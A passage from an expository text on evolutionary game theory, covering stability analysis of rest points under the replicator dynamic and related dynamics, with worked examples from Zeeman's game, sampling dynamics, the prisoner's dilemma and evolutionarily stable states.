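Because the lower left block is zero, the eigenvalues are those of the two diagonal blocks. If m of the n strategies are in use, the upper left block provides m − 1 eigenvalues for tangent directions, and each of the n − m unused strategies provides one, for a total of n − 1. The upper right block affects how the mix of strategies in use responds as an unused strategy spreads or dies out, but it doesn't affect the eigenvalues.

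Hofbauer and Sigmund note that a rest point is a Nash equilibrium exactly when none of the unused strategies' eigenvalues is positive. A researcher who linearizes at every rest point without first filtering for Nash equilibria will therefore find that the states the filter would have removed are unstable.

If exactly two strategies are in use, the upper left block provides one eigenvalue,

λ = x_1 x_2 · d(F_1 − F_2)/dx_1,

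where the derivative measures how the payoff gap changes as players move from the second strategy to the first. For the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, this gives (2/9) · 3 = 2/3.

With more strategies in use, one has to exclude the transverse eigenvalue from the calculation. One way is to eliminate a variable by writing z_n as minus the sum of the other changes. Another, which suits a computer and is given in Sandholm's supplement, is to multiply the derivative matrix on the right by Φ = I − (1/n)11′, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry. Φ leaves tangent directions unchanged, so their eigenvalues do not change. The transverse eigenvalue becomes zero, with eigenvector (1, 1, …, 1), and can be ignored.

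### From the linear dynamic back to the real one

The linear dynamic is only an approximation, but the Hartman–Grobman theorem connects its stability to that of the replicator dynamic when no eigenvalue has a zero real part. Under this condition, a continuous and reversible change of coordinates turns the paths of the replicator dynamic near the rest point into the paths of the linear one. If every real part is negative, the paths of the linear dynamic shrink toward zero, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

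The eigenvalues at a linearly stable equilibrium also determine how fast small disturbances shrink. If the real part closest to zero is −a, the disturbances eventually shrink roughly like e^(−at). If the eigenvalues are complex, a full turn around the equilibrium takes about 2π divided by the size of the imaginary part.

A single eigenvalue with a positive real part makes the equilibrium unstable, even if all the others have negative real parts. The population may still converge to it from some states. By the stable manifold theorem, if k eigenvalues have negative real parts and the rest have positive ones, these states form a surface of dimension k. If the population states form a triangle and there is one eigenvalue of each sign, the surface is a curve. The curve has no area, so a population that starts at random has zero probability of being on it, but it often marks the boundary between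 the basins of attraction of two stable equilibria.

### Hines's lemma

Computing eigenvalues by hand is laborious if many strategies are in use, and computing them numerically is impossible if the payoffs contain unknown parameters. A lemma in *Three characterizations of population strategy stability* (Hines, 1980) often makes the computation unnecessary.

Suppose first that all strategies are in use. The linearized dynamic is then dz/dt = QDz, where D is the matrix of payoff derivatives and Q has entries x_i(1 − x_i) on the diagonal and −x_i x_j elsewhere. Q is symmetric, and for any list z,

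z′Qz = Σ_i x_i z_i² − (Σ_i x_i z_i)².

This is the variance of the numbers z_i with weights x_i, so it is positive unless all the z_i are equal. They can't all be equal if z is nonzero and sums to zero, so Q is positive definite in tangent directions. By Hines's lemma, if Q has these properties and D is negative definite in tangent directions, meaning that z′Dz < 0 for every nonzero z that sums to zero, then every eigenvalue of QD for tangent directions has a negative real part.

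The proof is short when the eigenvalue λ is real. Let z be its eigenvector, so QDz = λz. Since Q is invertible on tangent directions, there is a nonzero tangent list y with Qy = z. Then Q(Dz − λy) = 0, so Dz and λy differ only by a constant added to every entry. Multiplying by z removes that constant, because z sums to zero, and leaves

z′Dz = λ z′y = λ y′Qy.

The left-hand side is negative and y′Qy is positive, so λ is negative. If λ is complex, applying the same steps to the real and imaginary parts of its eigenvector shows that the real part of λ is negative.

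The expression z′Dz is the sum of z_i ΔF_i, which compares the payoff changes of the strategies players join with those of the strategies they leave. If it is negative for every possible move, any shift of players makes the strategies they join worse relative to the ones they leave. Crowding has this effect on roads, whereas in the coordination game a shift makes the strategies players join relatively better.

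If some strategies are unused, the researcher applies the lemma to the block for the strategies in use and checks that each unused strategy earns strictly less than the average. An equilibrium that passes both checks is a regular ESS, so every regular ESS is linearly stable under the replicator dynamic.

The same argument can also show that an equilibrium is unstable. If z′Dz is positive for every tangent z, all the eigenvalues have positive real parts, and the population moves away from the equilibrium after any disturbance. If z′Dz is positive for some disturbances and negative for others, the lemma doesn't apply and one has to compute the eigenvalues.

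### When the largest real part is zero

Sandholm gives two small games in which the largest eigenvalue is zero at a stable equilibrium. In one, the first strategy always earns 1 and the second earns x_1 − ε, where ε ≥ 0. At the equilibrium where everyone plays the first strategy, the eigenvalue is the second strategy's excess payoff, −ε. If ε = 0, the two strategies earn the same there, so the eigenvalue is zero.

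A direct argument is enough here. With ε = 0, the share of the second strategy follows

dx_2/dt = −x_2² (1 − x_2),

which is negative whenever both strategies are in use. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable, but the return is slow. The share of the second strategy takes about 92 units of time to fall from 0.1 to 0.01. With ε = 1, the same fall takes about 2.3 units.

In the other game, the second strategy always earns 0 and the first earns (x_2 − 1/2)³. At equilibrium, half the population plays each strategy, and the derivative of the payoff gap is zero. When more than half the population plays the first strategy, its payoff is negative, so the population returns to the equilibrium, although halving a displacement of 0.1 takes about 610 units of time. If the first strategy instead earns (x_1 − 1/2)³, its payoff is positive when more than half the population plays it, so the equilibrium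 is unstable. The linearized dynamic is the same in both games, so the derivative matrix alone can't distinguish them.

With three or more strategies, a direct argument usually means finding a Lyapunov function, a function L that is zero at the equilibrium and positive at all other nearby states. If L never rises along a path near the equilibrium, the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable, because a population that starts where L is small can't get out to where L is larger. If L falls at every nearby state other than the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. Carvalho notes that there is no general recipe for L and that finding one takes guesswork.

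Ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors needs a Lyapunov function because the eigenvalues at the centre are ±i/√3, and their zero real parts leave its stability undecided. The percentage growth rate of the product of the three shares is the sum of the strategies' growth rates, F_R + F_P + F_S − 3F̄. With equal wins and losses, both the sum of the payoffs and the average payoff are zero, so the product never changes. Let L = 1/27 − x_R x_P x_S, which is zero at the centre and positive elsewhere. Since L stays constant, a population that starts near the centre stays near it but can't converge to it.

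A zero eigenvalue may also mean that the equilibrium belongs to a line of equilibria. In that case it can't be asymptotically stable by itself, because a population that moves to a neighboring equilibrium stays there.

Linearization also can't be applied directly where payoffs have a kink, because the derivative doesn't exist there. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) has payoffs that switch form when one of its two variables, x, crosses a threshold σ. The two variables can vary independently, so the model's 2 × 2 derivative matrix has no transverse eigenvalue to remove. The paper uses a different derivative matrix on each side of the threshold, and takes a one-sided limit for an equilibrium exactly on it. Each one-sided matrix describes paths only while they stay on its side. If paths near such an equilibrium cross back and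 forth, the two sets of eigenvalues don't in general prove stability, and a Lyapunov function is safer.

### Zeeman's game

Zeeman, in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, published in 1980, introduced a game with three strategies that requires most of these tools. Its payoff matrix has the rows (0, 6, −4), (−3, 0, 5) and (−1, 3, 0), so the payoffs are

- F_1 = 6x_2 − 4x_3,
- F_2 = −3x_1 + 5x_3,
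- F_3 = −x_1 + 3x_2.

The game has six rest points. Three are the states where everyone plays the same strategy. The other three are mixtures in which all the strategies in use earn the same payoff. These are (4/5, 0, 1/5), (0, 5/8, 3/8) and the centre, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). No rest point mixes only the first and second strategies, because the first always earns more when only those two are in use.

Three of the six rest points are unstable because an unused strategy would earn more than those in use. Where everyone plays the second strategy, the first and third would both earn more, and where everyone plays the third, the second would. At (0, 5/8, 3/8), the second and third strategies earn 15/8 and the first would earn 9/4. This difference of 3/8 is small, so a group playing the first strategy that starts as one player in a million would take about 25 units of time to reach 1 percent of the population.

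Three Nash equilibria remain. When everyone plays the first strategy, the three strategies' payoffs are 0, −3 and −1. This equilibrium is strict, and its eigenvalues are the excess payoffs of the two unused strategies, −3 and −1.

At (4/5, 0, 1/5), strategies 1 and 3 each earn −4/5 and strategy 2 would earn −7/5, so one eigenvalue is the difference, −3/5. Along the edge where only strategies 1 and 3 are used, F_1 − F_3 = 5x_1 − 4, so the formula for two strategies gives the other eigenvalue, (4/5)(1/5) · 5 = 4/5. Because this eigenvalue is positive, the equilibrium is unstable.

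At the centre all strategies are in use and earn 2/3. Hines's lemma doesn't apply, because z′Dz equals 12 for z = (2, −1, −1) and −8 for z = (0, 1, −1). Substituting z_3 = −z_1 − z_2 into the linearized dynamic gives

- dz_1/dt = (17z_1 + 22z_2)/9,
- dz_2/dt = (−19z_1 − 23z_2)/9.

The sum of the eigenvalues is the sum of the diagonal entries, (17 − 23)/9 = −2/3. Their product is the determinant, (−17 · 23 + 22 · 19)/81 = 1/3. They therefore solve λ² + (2/3)λ + 1/3 = 0, and

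λ = −1/3 ± i√2/3.

The real part is negative, so the centre is linearly stable. A disturbed population spirals back to it. One full turn takes about 13 units of time and leaves about 1 percent of the original displacement.

| Rest point | Tangent eigenvalues | Transverse eigenvalue | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | −1/3 ± i√2/3 | −2/3 | Stable equilibrium |
| (1, 0, 0) | −3, −1 | 0 | Stable equilibrium |
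| (4/5, 0, 1/5) | 4/5, −3/5 | 4/5 | Unstable equilibrium |
| (0, 5/8, 3/8) | 3/8, −15/8 | −15/8 | Not an equilibrium |
| (0, 1, 0) | 6, 3 | 0 | Not an equilibrium |
| (0, 0, 1) | 5, −4 | 0 | Not an equilibrium |

The stability test thus keeps two of the three equilibria. A researcher who used all the eigenvalues of the full 3 × 3 matrices could misjudge two of the equilibria. At the strict equilibrium, the eigenvalues are 0, −3 and −1, and the zero could be mistaken for a borderline case that needs a Lyapunov function. At (4/5, 0, 1/5), the eigenvalue 4/5 appears twice, which suggests that disturbances grow in two directions and shrink in one, but within the triangle they grow in one direction and shrink in the other.

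The count matters at (4/5, 0, 1/5) because the one shrinking direction is the direction in which the curve separating the two basins of attraction reaches this equilibrium. The curve begins where everyone plays the second strategy. Near the equilibrium, states on the curve differ from it by multiples of (−8, 7, 1). So if seven players take up the second strategy, the population returns to this equilibrium only if eight leave the first and one joins the third. With slightly more players on the first strategy, the population goes to the strict equilibrium, and with slightly fewer, it goes to the centre.

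The centre is stable although it is not an ESS. Suppose the population moves to (0.36, 0.32, 0.32). The average payoff is then about 0.589, but people playing the three strategies in equal proportions would average only 0.587, so the ESS condition fails. The first strategy earns 0.64, and its share at first rises to about 0.37. Zeeman explains that this growth helps the third strategy to spread, which wipes out the first strategy's advantage, and the second strategy then spreads at the expense of the third. Hines also describes populations that certain newcomers can invade but that evolve back, on average, to the original equilibrium. Zeeman concluded that stability under the dynamic captures resistance to mutation better than the ESS condition does.

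The eigenvalues don't show how far the basin of the centre extends. For that, Zeeman found a function that works across the whole interior of the triangle. With its sign reversed, so that it falls over time, it is

W = x_1⁴ x_2⁵ x_3⁻¹⁰ (4x_1 + 5x_2 − 10x_3).

Differentiating along the replicator dynamic and collecting terms gives

dW/dt = −10 x_1⁴ x_2⁵ x_3⁻¹⁰ [2(x_1 + x_2 − 2x_3)² + (x_2 − x_3)²].

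The bracket is zero only if all three shares are equal, so W falls along every path in the interior except at the centre, where it takes its lowest value, −1. This rules out cycles. It also identifies a large part of the centre's basin of attraction. If 10x_3 exceeds 4x_1 + 5x_2, W is negative and stays negative, which keeps the population away from the edges of the triangle. Since W can stop falling only at the centre, the population converges there. In particular, this happens whenever more than a third of the population play the third strategy and at least a few play each of the others.

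Zeeman also interpreted the equations as a model of three chemicals that affect one another's growth, with shares of a mixture instead of a population. If a chemist adds them in the right order, the mixture ends up at the centre and all three survive, but otherwise only the first survives.

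## Why do strict equilibria pass the test?

The coordination game has two strict equilibria and Zeeman's game has one, and all three are linearly stable under the replicator dynamic. The same is true of every strict equilibrium in every game.

### The replicator case

Let e_k be the state in which everyone plays strategy k. With only one strategy in use, the eigenvalues are just the excess payoffs of the unused strategies. For strategy j this is

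F_j(e_k) − F_k(e_k),

which is minus the loss that a player suffers by deviating to j. At a strict equilibrium every deviation causes a loss, so all the eigenvalues are negative.

The size of each loss determines how fast that deviation dies out. In Zeeman's game, when everyone plays the first strategy, deviating to the second lowers a player's payoff by 3 and deviating to the third lowers it by 1. If 1 percent of the population switches to each, then after 3 units of time about one player in a million still plays the second strategy, but about five in ten thousand still play the third. The population recovers only as fast as the deviation with the smallest loss dies out, so the distance to equilibrium eventually shrinks like e^(−dt), where d is that loss. An equilibrium whose smallest loss is 0.01 is also strict, but the population takes a hundred times as long to return to it as to one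 whose smallest loss is 1.

This argument relies on the formula of the replicator dynamic. Real people may adjust in some other way, and an analyst seldom knows the exact rule they follow.

### Positive correlation

In *Local Stability of Strict Equilibria under Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a draft of a paper published in 2014, Sandholm (2012) looked for a condition on the adjustment rule that would guarantee stability whatever the rule's formula. Assuming that the best strategy always gains players would immediately imply that a strict equilibrium is stable, but Sandholm considered this assumption stronger than it seems. If nearly everyone already plays the best strategy and another has almost the same payoff, a few people might well switch to the other.

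He started instead from a weaker condition called positive correlation. Write V_i for the rate at which the share of strategy i changes, dx_i/dt. A dynamic satisfies positive correlation if, at every state where the population is moving,

Σ_i V_i F_i > 0.

This inequality covers all the strategies together, so the best strategy may lose players as long as other strategies with good payoffs gain enough to make up for it. The name comes from statistics. The inequality holds exactly when V_i and F_i are positively correlated across strategies, counting each strategy once.

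Sandholm's theorem needs slightly more. Strong positive correlation holds in a region if there is a fixed number c > 0 such that the correlation is at least c at every state in the region where the population is moving. The correlation is

Σ_i V_i F_i / (|V| · |ΦF|),

where ΦF is the list of payoffs with their simple mean subtracted from each, and |·| is the length of a list, the square root of its sum of squares. Geometrically, this is the cosine of the angle between the direction in which the population moves and the direction of the payoffs. Positive correlation keeps the angle below 90 degrees, and strong positive correlation keeps it a fixed distance below. With only two strategies the correlation is always 1 or −1, so the two conditions are the same.

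### The theorem and its proof

By the theorem, a strict equilibrium e_k is Lyapunov stable under any dynamic that satisfies strong positive correlation at all states near e_k. If there is also no other rest point nearby, e_k is asymptotically stable.

The proof uses the Lyapunov function

L(x) = (e_k − x)′F(e_k) = Σ_{i≠k} x_i (F_k(e_k) − F_i(e_k)).

This is the total share of deviators, with each deviator weighted by the loss that his strategy causes at the equilibrium. Every loss is positive, so L is zero at e_k and positive everywhere else. Along a path, L changes at the rate

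dL/dt = −Σ_i V_i F_i(e_k).

Strong positive correlation is about payoffs at the current state x, whereas this formula contains payoffs at e_k. Since payoffs change continuously, the two lists point in nearly the same direction when x is close to e_k. Sandholm chooses a neighborhood small enough that replacing one direction with the other changes the cosine by less than c/2. The cosine of the angle between V and the payoffs at e_k is then greater than c − c/2 = c/2, and therefore

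dL/dt < −(c/2) · |V| · |ΦF(e_k)|,

which is negative whenever the population is moving. This makes e_k Lyapunov stable. The fixed bound c matters in this step. If the correlation could shrink toward zero near the equilibrium, the small difference between the two lists of payoffs might be enough to make L rise.

### How the equilibrium strategy can lose players

L can fall while the number of deviators rises, if deviators move to strategies with smaller payoff losses. For example, suppose three strategies always give payoffs of 1, 0.9 and 0. Everyone playing the first is a strict equilibrium, and L = 0.1x_2 + x_3. Suppose also that half a percent of the population plays the second strategy and half a percent the third, and that players move to the second strategy from the first at a rate of 1 and from the third at a rate of 2. The shares of the three strategies then change at rates of −1,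 3 and −2. The correlation between these rates and the payoffs is about 0.58, so the condition allows this movement, and L falls even though the equilibrium strategy is losing players.

The first strategy can't keep losing players for long. When the third strategy has no players left, the first still has 98.75 percent. At that point x_3 can't fall any further, so V_3 ≥ 0. Substituting V_2 = −V_1 − V_3 into the positive correlation condition gives 0.1V_1 − 0.9V_3 > 0, so V_1 is positive and the first strategy must gain. Sandholm describes the same effect geometrically. Near the edge of the simplex, a path that has to keep lowering L without leaving the simplex must turn sharply toward the equilibrium.

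The deviators can also never make up more than 5.5 percent of the population, because L starts at 0.0055 and every deviator contributes at least 0.1 times his share to it.

### Why convergence needs an isolated rest point

Strong positive correlation places no restriction on states where the population is at rest, so the theorem can't rule out a population that stops short of the equilibrium. Suppose that in the coordination game people switch only if they would gain more than 1.5, perhaps because switching is a nuisance. When nearly everyone plays the first strategy, a player of the second would gain only about 1 by switching, so he doesn't. Every state in which at least a sixth of the population plays the first strategy is then a rest point. The strict equilibrium where everyone plays the first strategy is Lyapunov stable, but the population doesn't return to it after a small disturbance.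 Even the mixed equilibrium is Lyapunov stable under this rule.

The replicator dynamic has no other rest points near a strict equilibrium. At a rest point, all strategies in use earn the same payoff, but near a strict equilibrium the equilibrium strategy is in use and earns more than all the others.

### Which dynamics satisfy the condition

Sandholm proves that three large families of dynamics satisfy strong positive correlation near every strict equilibrium: the imitative dynamics, the excess payoff dynamics (people switch only to strategies with above-average payoffs) and the pairwise comparison dynamics (people switch only to strategies with higher payoffs than their current one).

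Near e_k, only strategy k has an above-average payoff, so under an excess payoff dynamic everyone who switches goes to k. If the payoff to k near e_k exceeds that of every other strategy by at least d, the sum Σ_i V_i F_i divided by |V| is at least d/√2. Under an imitative dynamic, every other strategy has a negative growth rate. Under a pairwise comparison dynamic, some deviators may move from a bad strategy to a less bad one, but a fixed fraction of them switches directly to k and nobody leaves k.

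In all three families the equilibrium strategy gains players near e_k, so the simpler function 1 − x_k would also suffice to prove stability. The theorem's extra generality is useful for other rules, about which an analyst may know little more than that people tend to move toward better payoffs. Sandholm also extends the theorem to games with a separate population for each role, where the condition must hold in each population.

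### When people look at a few other players

In all these dynamics, the movement of the population depends on the payoffs F_i(x) at the current state, which people in a large population may not know. They might instead respond to what a few others are doing. Under the k-sampling best response dynamic, a person who revises draws k others at random (k now stands for the sample size) and chooses the strategy that would do best if the whole population were like the sample.

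Sandholm works out the case of a coordination game in which two players of the first strategy earn 1 each, two players of the second earn k − 1 + ε each for some small ε > 0, and players who fail to match earn 0. Suppose that a sample contains just one player of the second strategy. Judged by this sample, the first strategy pays (k − 1)/k and the second pays (k − 1 + ε)/k, which is slightly more. A person therefore chooses the first strategy only if everyone in the sample plays it, which happens with probability (1 − x_2)^k. If each person revises once per unit of time on average, then

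dx_2/dt = 1 − (1 − x_2)^k − x_2 = (1 − x_2) − (1 − x_2)^k.

For k ≥ 2 this is positive whenever both strategies are in use. The state where everyone plays the first strategy is a strict equilibrium, but it is unstable. With k = 4, the second strategy grows from one player in a million to 1 percent of the population in about 3 units of time. Under the replicator dynamic, it would need almost a quarter of the population before it could spread.

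This doesn't contradict the theorem, because positive correlation fails here. Near the unstable equilibrium, the second strategy gains players although its payoff is lower. Most people who revise see only players of the first strategy, but a fraction of about kx_2 see one player of the second and overestimate how common it is. Players of the second strategy give it up at a rate of only x_2, so it spreads.

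With ε = 1 and k = 2, this is the coordination game of the running example. If people look at two others, the equilibrium with payoff 1 is unstable, and the population moves to the better equilibrium from any state where at least a few people play the second strategy. If they look at four others, a person chooses the second strategy only if at least two of the four play it. The equilibrium with payoff 1 is then stable, but it withstands a switch by only about 23 percent of the population, compared with a third under the replicator dynamic.

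Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux (2015), in *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection*, prove that if a strategy is the unique best response whenever at least 1/k of the population plays it, then under k-sampling the population converges to it from almost every state. Some samples can be large. In one of their examples, a person who samples four players adopts the strategy if even one of them plays it, and the result holds if at least 37 percent of samples have size four, however large the others are.

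A game of Peyton Young's has three strategies and a payoff matrix with rows (6, 0, 0), (5, 7, 5) and (0, 5, 8). All three pure states are strict equilibria, so all three are locally stable under the replicator dynamic. If people instead best respond to a sample of two players, they choose the first strategy only when both players in the sample use it, so it dies out. When one player in the sample uses the second strategy and the other uses the third, the third is the better response, since it pays 6.5 on average against 6 for the second. Almost every path therefore ends with everyone playing the third strategy.

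### When people try each strategy a few times

People who respond to a sample in this way still have to know the payoffs of the game. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) calls them "rational responders". Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein proposed a less demanding procedure in 1998. For example, a newcomer to a city tries each route to work a few times and then sticks with the one that was fastest on average. He doesn't need to know how the other drivers are spread over the roads, or even that he is playing a game.

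*Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Sethi, 2000) turned this procedure into a dynamic. A person who revises tries every strategy once, each time against a new opponent, and adopts the one that gave the highest payoff. The share of people playing each strategy moves toward the probability that it gives the highest payoff in such a trial. Sethi applied the dynamic to a game whose payoff matrix has the rows (2, 5, 8), (1, 4, 7) and (0, 3, 6). The first strategy gives a higher payoff than the others whatever the opponent plays, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to play it.

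Suppose a small share δ of the population plays something else. Someone testing the first strategy will almost certainly meet another player of it and earn 2. If he meets a deviator while testing the second or third strategy, he earns at least 3 and adopts that strategy. The chance of this is about 2δ, because it can happen in either of two tests. The deviators give up their strategies at a rate of only δ, so their share grows at a proportional rate of about 1, and the equilibrium is unstable. Sethi finds that the population can settle where about 52 percent play the first strategy and the rest play the two inferior ones.

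Sethi gives a general condition for instability in two-player games. An equilibrium is unstable if, against every deviation i, at least two other strategies earn more than the equilibrium strategy earns against itself. With three or more players, one such strategy is enough, because each test then involves at least two opponents who might deviate. The condition covers many public goods games. With at least three players, the equilibrium in which nobody contributes is unstable if two contributions of a dollar return more than a dollar to each player.

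Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019), in *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, studied the same procedure with more tests per strategy. They found that deviators can destabilize an equilibrium either by raising the payoff of another deviation that someone is testing, as in Sethi's game, or by lowering the payoff of the equilibrium strategy while someone is testing it.

A small public goods game shows how damaging the second effect can be. Three people each decide whether to pay 1, and every payment gives 1.2 to each of the three. Paying is the best choice whatever the others do, because the payer gets back more than he pays, and everyone does best when everyone pays. If all of them pay, each earns 2.6, while a lone player who refuses earns 2.4. Now suppose people test each choice five times. Someone who meets a single refuser while testing payment earns 4 · 2.6 + 1.4 = 11.8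 from paying and 5 · 2.4 = 12 from refusing, so he stops paying. He meets ten opponents while testing payment, so this happens with a probability of about ten times the share of refusers, and the equilibrium is unstable. With seven or more tests, one refuser no longer changes the result, and the equilibrium is stable.

Every strict equilibrium becomes stable in this way once the number of tests is large enough. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2022), in *Stability of strict equilibria in best experienced payoff dynamics*, explain why the number needed is fairly easy to compute. Near the equilibrium, the chance of meeting two deviators in one round of tests is negligible, so it is enough to check what happens when a person meets exactly one.

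Sethi's method can also choose between two strict equilibria of a coordination game. Suppose two players of the first strategy earn 1 each, two players of the second earn 0, and mismatched players both lose, but the one using the second strategy loses more. If players test each strategy once, only the equilibrium with payoff 1 is stable. *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* (2025) has the same result with a separate population for each player. The eigenvalues are 1 and −3 at the equilibrium with payoff 0, and both are −1 at the equilibrium with payoff 1.

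### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2021), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, applied the procedure to the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is the dominant strategy. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1 + g and the cooperator earns −l, where g and l are positive. Sethi had shown that with one test per strategy, the population always ends up defecting.

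When people test each action k ≥ 2 times, defection is stable if l > 1/(k − 1) and unstable if l < 1/(k − 1). Suppose nearly everyone defects. A person who tests cooperation k times meets exactly one cooperator with probability about k times the share of cooperators. He then gains 1 from that meeting and loses l in each of the others, for a total of 1 − (k − 1)l, while his tests of defection bring 0. If l < 1/(k − 1), the total is positive, so he becomes a cooperator, and cooperation spreads.

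If g is also below 1/(k − 1), cooperation wins the test exactly when the person met more cooperators while testing cooperation than while testing defection. Let p be the share of cooperators. For k = 2 the dynamic is

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)³ + p²(1 − p²) − p.

The first term is the chance of meeting one cooperator while testing cooperation and none while testing defection. The second is the chance of meeting two cooperators while testing cooperation and at most one while testing defection. The right-hand side is positive for small p and reaches zero at p ≈ 0.28. The population converges to that share of cooperators from any state where both strategies are in use. The share is higher for larger k, but it stays below one half because the two sets of opponents come from the same population, so each is equally likely to contain more cooperators than the other.

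| Tests per strategy | g and l must be below | Long-run share of cooperators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no limit | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 28.2% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 33.2% |
| 10 | 1/9 | 41.0% |
| 100 | 1/99 | 47.2% |

If g and l stay fixed and k grows, the limit 1/(k − 1) eventually falls below l and defection becomes stable, so the table doesn't mean that more testing leads to more cooperation in a given game. When l = 0.4, for example, defection is stable with one test, unstable with two or three, and stable again with four or more.

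Arigapudi and colleagues compare their results with Friederike Mengel's survey of 29 laboratory sessions, in which people played the game against strangers and cooperated 37 percent of the time on average. Cooperation fell as l rose but did not depend on g, which fits the stability condition. The level of cooperation fits less well. With two or three tests, which Arigapudi and colleagues consider the most realistic numbers, the model allows at most 33 percent, and it predicts no cooperation when l exceeds 1, the median value in the survey. Some cooperation would also arise if people cared about one another's payoffs or made mistakes when little was at stake, but Arigapudi and colleagues argue that these explanations account less well for the roles of g and l.

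### Imitation from single matches

Strict equilibria can remain stable even when people have limited information. As Sandholm and colleagues note, Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that the imitation rule behind the replicator dynamic still produces that dynamic when people compare the results of single matches, because good and bad luck cancel out on average.

Strict equilibria remain stable even if people copy anyone who did better, however small the difference. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) studies this rule and proves that a population returns to a strict equilibrium if fewer than about 29 percent deviate. A deviator has usually just met a player of the equilibrium strategy and done badly. He is also likely to observe someone who plays that strategy and did well, so he switches back. A player of the equilibrium strategy leaves it only if he observes a deviator and at least one of the two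 has just had an unusual opponent. Each event is rare, so the chance of both is of order δ², where δ is again the share of deviators, and far fewer people leave the equilibrium strategy than return to it. People who test every strategy themselves don't need to find a deviator to copy, so a single unusual opponent can be enough to make them switch.

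## Which mixed equilibria pass the test?

A mixed equilibrium can't be strict, because all the strategies in use earn the same payoff. A player who switches among them loses nothing at first, so whether the population returns to the equilibrium depends on how the switch changes payoffs. It returns in Rock-Paper-Scissors with a win of 2 and a loss of 1, but not in the coordination game.

A researcher can compute eigenvalues for each mixed equilibrium, but two general conditions on payoffs also guarantee stability. One is that the equilibrium is an evolutionarily stable state (ESS), and the other applies to games with a potential function.

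A made-up game helps to illustrate both. Musicians meet in random pairs, and each has chosen the piano, the violin or the drums. A pianist and a violinist who meet earn 2 each, and so do two drummers. All other pairs earn nothing. The payoffs are F_P = 2x_V for the piano, F_V = 2x_P for the violin and F_D = 2x_D for the drums. There are three equilibria:

- Everyone drums and earns 2. This equilibrium is strict.
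- Half play the piano and half the violin. All earn 1, and a drummer would earn 0.
- A third of the population plays each instrument, and all earn 2/3.

### Evolutionarily stable states

A state x* is an ESS if

x*′F(x) > x′F(x) for every other state x close to x*.

The right-hand side is the average payoff in a population at x. The left-hand side is what a small group would earn in that population if its members used the strategies in the proportions x*.

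The condition holds at the duet equilibrium, (1/2, 1/2, 0). If 60 percent play the piano and 40 percent the violin, pianists earn 0.8 and violinists 1.2. The population then averages 0.96, while a group split evenly between the two instruments would average 1. The condition fails at the three-way equilibrium. If the shares become (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), a group split evenly among the three strategies would average 0.667, less than the population's 0.68.

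Maynard Smith and Price had in mind a population in which everyone plays the same mixed strategy, so comparing whole groups was natural. Sandholm finds this interpretation somewhat strained when each person plays a single pure strategy, but he keeps the condition because it implies stability under many dynamics.

The original definition requires that x* be a Nash equilibrium and that, if some other mix y earns as much as x* when the population is at x*, then x* earns more than y when the population is at y. In the duet equilibrium, the mixes that earn as much as x* are those without drummers. If a share p of the population plays the piano and the rest play the violin, the population earns 4p(1 − p) on average, which is less than 1 unless p = 1/2, while x* earns 1. In games with more general payoffs, the second condition need only hold for mixes close to x*. Sandholm proves that the two definitions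 agree if payoffs do not change too abruptly.

A third version of the condition considers a group with a mix y ≠ x* entering a population at x*, instead of x* invading its neighbors. The state x* has a uniform invasion barrier if there is a fixed share ε̄ > 0 such that, whatever their mix, invaders earn less than the incumbents when they make up less than ε̄ of the population. This is also equivalent to x* being an ESS.

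At the duet equilibrium, drummers can invade with a smaller share of the population than any other mix of invaders. If their share is ε, they earn 2ε and the incumbents earn 1 − ε, so the invasion fails if ε is below 1/3. The uniform invasion barrier is therefore 1/3.

The word "uniform" matters only when payoffs are nonlinear. In that case, there may be a barrier against every mix but no common one, because the barriers for different mixes come arbitrarily close to zero, and the state is then not an ESS. In games where players are matched in pairs, a barrier against each mix implies a common one.

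### Why an ESS is asymptotically stable

Taylor and Jonker proved stability from eigenvalues, which required a slightly stronger condition than ESS. A Lyapunov function works for every ESS. It is the relative entropy of x* given x, a measure of how far one list of shares is from another:

H(x) = Σ_i x*_i log(x*_i / x_i),

where the sum runs over the strategies in use at x*. To see that H is never negative, write −H as the average of log(x_i / x*_i) with weights x*_i. The logarithm is concave, so this average is at most the logarithm of Σ_i x_i, which is at most log 1 = 0. Equality holds only at x = x*.

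Now follow H along a path of the replicator dynamic. Only the shares x_i change over time, so

dH/dt = −Σ_i x*_i · (dx_i/dt) / x_i.

The replicator dynamic makes (dx_i/dt) / x_i equal to the excess payoff F_i − F̄. Therefore

dH/dt = −Σ_i x*_i (F_i − F̄) = −(x*′F(x) − F̄) = −(x*′F(x) − x′F(x)).

The last bracket is the advantage in the definition of an ESS. It is positive at every other state near x*, so H falls there, and x* is asymptotically stable.

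In the musicians' game, H for the duet equilibrium is −½ log(4x_P x_V). At (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) it equals 0.223 and falls at a rate of 0.08. H also gives an estimate of the basin of attraction. The ESS inequality holds at every state other than x* where fewer than a third of the population drum, which is the case whenever x_P x_V > 1/9. The product x_P x_V rises as H falls, so if it starts above 1/9, it stays above 1/9 and the population converges to the duet equilibrium. For example, this happens if half the population plays the piano, a quarter the violin and a quarter the drums.

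*A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026) writes the same function as the product of the shares, each raised to the power x*_i. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, where each x*_i is 1/3, this is the cube root of the product of shares used in the earlier Lyapunov function. The paper also covers matching games whose only interior equilibrium is not an ESS. If no disturbance z makes z′Dz positive, the equilibrium is still Lyapunov stable. If every disturbance makes z′Dz positive, all interior paths that start away from the equilibrium go to the edge of the simplex.

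### Isolated equilibria and unique ones

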